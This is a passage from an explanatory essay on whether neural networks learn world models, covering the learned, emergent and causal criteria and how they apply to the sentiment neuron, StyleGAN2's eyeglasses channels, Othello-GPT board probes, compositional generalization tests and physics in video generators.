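On the left, φ simplifies the world directly, as a person does when drawing the floor plan. On the right, α is the observation, f₁ is the network's computation up to its internal state Z, and g extracts M from Z. Both φ and g have to be simple, since a complicated g could compute the floor plan by itself. A simple g might be a linear function or just return the value of one neuron. Real networks make mistakes, so the two sides only have to agree approximately.

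Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M off the input | Information that was already plain in the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M off the output | Information that the task itself asks for |
| Causal | M predicts some aspect of the output, including after someone changes the internal state | Information that the network ignores |

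Their example is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best methods of the time. The world includes the reviewer's opinion, writing the review is the observation, and M is the sentiment. A person's label for the review serves as φ, and g reads the value of the neuron. Neither a single character of the review nor the predicted next character reveals the sentiment, so by the standard of reading one value the model is both learned and emergent. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore causally affects the sentiment of the output, although it doesn't determine the next character.

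### Glasses on a face that doesn't exist

For StyleGAN2, M could be whether a person wears glasses, and g could read the value of an eyeglasses channel such as (3,288). The problem is with α, because StyleGAN2's input is a list of random numbers rather than a photo of a real person, so there is nothing for the left side of the equation to describe. The sentiment neuron could misjudge a sarcastic review, but the eyeglasses channel can't be wrong, because it describes a possible face and there is no fact about an invented person for it to misjudge.

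Training does connect the generator to the world, but only at the level of the whole collection. If the generator matches its training photographs, glasses appear in the same share of its portraits as in the photographs. Even this match is only approximate. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that attribute frequencies shift between training pictures and generated ones. The shifts were larger in BigGAN and small diffusion models than in large diffusion models, although all these models had similar image quality scores.

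Inversion supplies part of the missing observation. Someone can photograph a real person, search for the code that reproduces the photograph, and read the eyeglasses channel, which can then be right or wrong about whether the person is wearing glasses. But inversion finds a picture that the generator can draw, which may show something other than what was photographed. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* inverted photographs of other places with a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, and a dining table with a white tablecloth came back looking like a bed with a white sheet. StyleGAN2 also never needed to recognise glasses in a photograph to draw them. The search or encoder does all the observing, so a correct reading would be an achievement of the combined system.

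If the random vector z is the input, any connection between its numbers and glasses comes from training, because those numbers mean nothing beforehand. Whether the channels meet the formal condition for being learned depends on whether an equally simple function could read the glasses off z. Functions that read a single number mostly could not, judging by the low completeness that Wu and colleagues measured for Z. The answer is less clear for linear functions, since Shen and colleagues' linear classifier could usually read glasses off Progressive GAN's random input.

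It is doubtful whether these channels are emergent. The finished portrait shows whether the face has glasses, and a generator that draws some faces with glasses and some without must differ internally between the two cases. The strict condition is easier to meet, because if g may read only one channel, the competing function may read only one pixel value, and no single pixel reliably reveals glasses. But a linear function of all the pixels might do quite well on aligned portraits, where the frames fall in nearly the same place each time. The task doesn't require that changing a single number be enough to add or remove glasses. Depth is a better candidate for an emergent model because a picture doesn't display it directly, but it remains unclear whether the generator uses the depth information that researchers extracted from it.

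The causal condition is where the channels do best. It requires that

$$h(f_2(Z)) = \varphi_2(g(Z))$$

where f₂ is the rest of the network, h judges whether the finished picture shows glasses, and φ₂ predicts that judgement from M. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend checking this for internal states that the network wouldn't produce by itself. A single-channel edit does so, since in general no w gives the edited combination of styles. The match is still incomplete, because StyleGAN2 has four eyeglasses channels and the value of one doesn't settle whether a face has glasses.

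The channels may also work only on portraits like those in the training set. The paper calls a model that holds for a limited part of the world "local", and suggests that general-purpose systems may offer nothing better. So the eyeglasses channels are a causal and arguably learned description of possible portraits, but without inversion they don't model any specific thing.

### A board the network never saw

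Othello-GPT, a small language model, meets the criteria much more fully. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of the squares played, without giving it the board or the rules.

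Othello-GPT's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one of the opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, small networks that predict from the model's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. Measured against the altered board,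 the model's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, and its predictions after the adjustment averaged 0.12. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Linear probes had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes were trained to detect a disc's colour, while the model records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc that stays black counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black has to detect a signal that reverses with every move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding a vector for one of these states to the activations changed the predicted moves about as reliably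 as the earlier method.

A world model must be learned, so it matters which information about this board is found inside the network. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, because a disc never leaves the board, so finding that information is unremarkable. But a disc's colour depends on every capture since it was placed, and no linear function of the moves gives that. The colours also can't be read off the output, which only predicts the next move.

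StyleGAN2 and Othello-GPT both respond sensibly to internal states that never occurred in training. But in Othello the moves determine the board state, so researchers can check Othello-GPT's representation of it square by square.

Even Othello-GPT doesn't rely entirely on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it increasingly often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board still changed the moves late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models also learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent.

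### Combinations missing from the training pictures

A network that has separated smiles from glasses might be able to draw a smiling person with glasses even if no training picture showed one. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of recombination in GANs and VAEs, using simple pictures with controlled features.

One set showed a disc with a red sector. The disc could have 5 sizes, 9 horizontal positions, 9 vertical positions and 5 proportions of red, which gives 2,025 combinations. The researchers trained each network on between 10 and 400 of them. With 10 or 20, the networks reproduced those combinations almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, they produced many new combinations while still covering nearly all the ones they were trained on. Changing the size of the network, or halving or doubling the number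 of pictures, made almost no difference.

Pictures of two coloured objects gave a similar result. In the training data, one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the possible colour pairs. When the data had 4 shape pairs and 4 colour pairs, the generator only occasionally drew those shapes in other colour pairs. With 9 of each, it drew them in all the colour pairs almost equally often. The overall share of pictures showing those shapes stayed about the same, so they appeared less often in their original colour pairs.

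GANs can recombine features, but this doesn't show that they have learned which combinations are possible. The generator spread the colours across shapes without any evidence that the shapes could have them. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this is a drawback when some objects come in only a few colours. The networks also produced new values of a single feature. After training on pictures that all had six dots, a generator produced pictures with four to nine.

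Giving a network separate inputs for two properties doesn't guarantee that it can combine them in new ways. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a blurry spot from its horizontal position x and vertical position y, so the inputs were perfectly disentangled by design. The training pictures included every value of x and every value of y, but never a spot in the central square.

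When asked for a spot in the missing square, the network drew several spots in the wrong places. Its picture was close to a sum of two others:

$$D(x,y) \approx D(x,\bar{y}) + D(\bar{x},y)$$

Here D is the network, and the bars mark an average over the input codes it received in training. The network overlaid spots from training that had the right x with spots from training that had the right y. Measurements of each layer showed that the two coordinates became more mixed toward the output image.

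Liang and colleagues found two ways to repair this. In one, the network first turned each coordinate into a pattern on a grid the size of the picture, and training penalised complicated patterns. In the other, they added training pictures of single stripes, each showing only x or only y. For a picture N pixels wide, adding stripes reduced the number of training examples needed from an amount proportional to N³ with spots alone to one proportional to N.

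StyleGAN2 resembles the repaired network in that each style scales a feature map already laid out like a picture. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues could put lipstick on men. But the spot experiment suggests that disentanglement scores alone don't establish that a network can combine features in new ways. A direct test would be to remove every smiling face with glasses from the training portraits, train StyleGAN2 on the rest, and turn up the smile and glasses channels together.

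### Things a generator leaves out

A floor plan for a robot vacuum cleaner can leave out the colour of the sofa, because the robot doesn't need it. What a GAN leaves out seems to depend more on what is hard to draw. To measure this, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* compares the area that each of 336 kinds of object covers in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 photographs. It combines the differences into a single distance that also takes account of which objects vary together. For bedrooms, the distances from the photographs were:

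| Pictures | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, an older GAN | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of the photographs | 5.57 |

StyleGAN came much closer than its predecessors but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Rarity doesn't explain all the omissions, since people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omitted people more.

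The researchers also looked for things that the generator couldn't draw. They split the generator into early and later layers and searched for the internal values that let the later layers best reproduce a photograph. The full generator can't draw anything that its later layers can't, so it probably can't draw whatever is missing from the best reproduction. The search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a faulty search is unlikely to explain what was missing. A person in the foreground was missing from one reproduction of a church photograph, and the parallel bars of a fence were missing from another.

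A list of clean channels doesn't show what the generator leaves out. A bedroom generator can have a lamp channel that works well and still represent a world with hardly any people in it. The discriminator should in principle penalise this omission, but the penalty evidently wasn't large enough to make the generator learn to draw people.

### Generators that predict what happens next

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, a world model has to do more than represent the present state s. It must also predict the next state s′ after an action a:

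$$s' = T(s, a)$$

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave this stronger requirement to future work. StyleGAN2 can't meet it, because its training photographs don't show what happened before or after they were taken. Raising the lamp channel gives another picture of a bedroom with the lamp on, not the next moment in the same bedroom. A still picture also lacks information needed to predict the next moment, such as which way a pendulum is swinging.

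Video generators can be tested on this, and they have learned some physical rules surprisingly well. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six existing video models further on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamp's angle θ follows the equation

$$L\,\ddot{\theta} = -g\sin\theta - \ddot{u}\cos\theta - 2\zeta\omega L\,\dot{\theta}$$

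where one dot means a speed and two dots an acceleration. The three terms on the right are the effects of gravity g, of the ceiling's movement u and of damping ζ. L is the effective length of the pendulum, and ω sets its natural rhythm. The models received the ceiling's motion, but nothing in their training objective referred to the equation.

All six models made the lamp swing most strongly when the ceiling moved at the lamp's natural frequency. Five also kept it on a circular arc and made large swings take longer than small ones, as with a real pendulum. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect contributed less than 1 per cent of the squared movement in the training videos, yet the five models reproduced it when given two seconds of motion.

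The researchers also changed the cause after six seconds by halving, replacing or stopping the ceiling's motion, and compared the new video with the equation's prediction. Wan, the most accurate model overall, followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately. Unlike changing an eyeglasses channel, this comparison tests an intervention against what would really happen.

The models did much worse when they had to start from a single frame. Only Wan then reproduced the slower large swings, and only in three of four repetitions. In videos from another model, Hunyuan, a lamp released at 60 degrees stayed at that angle. A single frame shows the lamp's position but not its speed, so the model has to infer that the lamp starts at rest. The models also handled brief events poorly. When a version of Wan trained on several systems showed a rocking block hitting the floor, the block lost only 31 per cent of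 the speed it should have lost. All these tests measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether the models meet the criteria for internal states.

The results are much less impressive across a wider range of physics. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight video models 40 tasks, measured quantities such as angles and periods in the videos, and scored the results out of 100. The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76. All eight scored 93 or more for showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels. They averaged only 26.61 for free fall, and at least 12 of those points came from visual consistency alone. None got any points for physics when showing ice containing a stone melt in water.

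The scoring seems sound under controlled conditions, since animations that followed the laws exactly averaged 97.53 for physics. It is less clearly sound for generated videos. The scores matched a human judge's ranking of pairs of videos 51.6 per cent of the time, though two human judges agreed with each other only 56.6 per cent of the time.

Interactive models come closest to the stronger sense of a world model, because a user can act and see what follows. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how one of them, Genie, learns its controls from raw video. Like StyleGAN2's channels, these controls have no built-in meaning, but each has a consistent effect. *WorldMark* (2026) gave ten interactive models equivalent commands in 500 situations. Some followed movement commands almost perfectly but barely responded to turning commands. The model with the best-looking pictures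 moved in the right direction least accurately.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question whether a system can learn how an environment works from watching video alone or must also act in it. Some training methods already use actions. *CAER* (2026), for example, compares a model's predictions with and without an action to find the parts of the scene that the action affects, then focuses training on the interactions there that the model still gets wrong.
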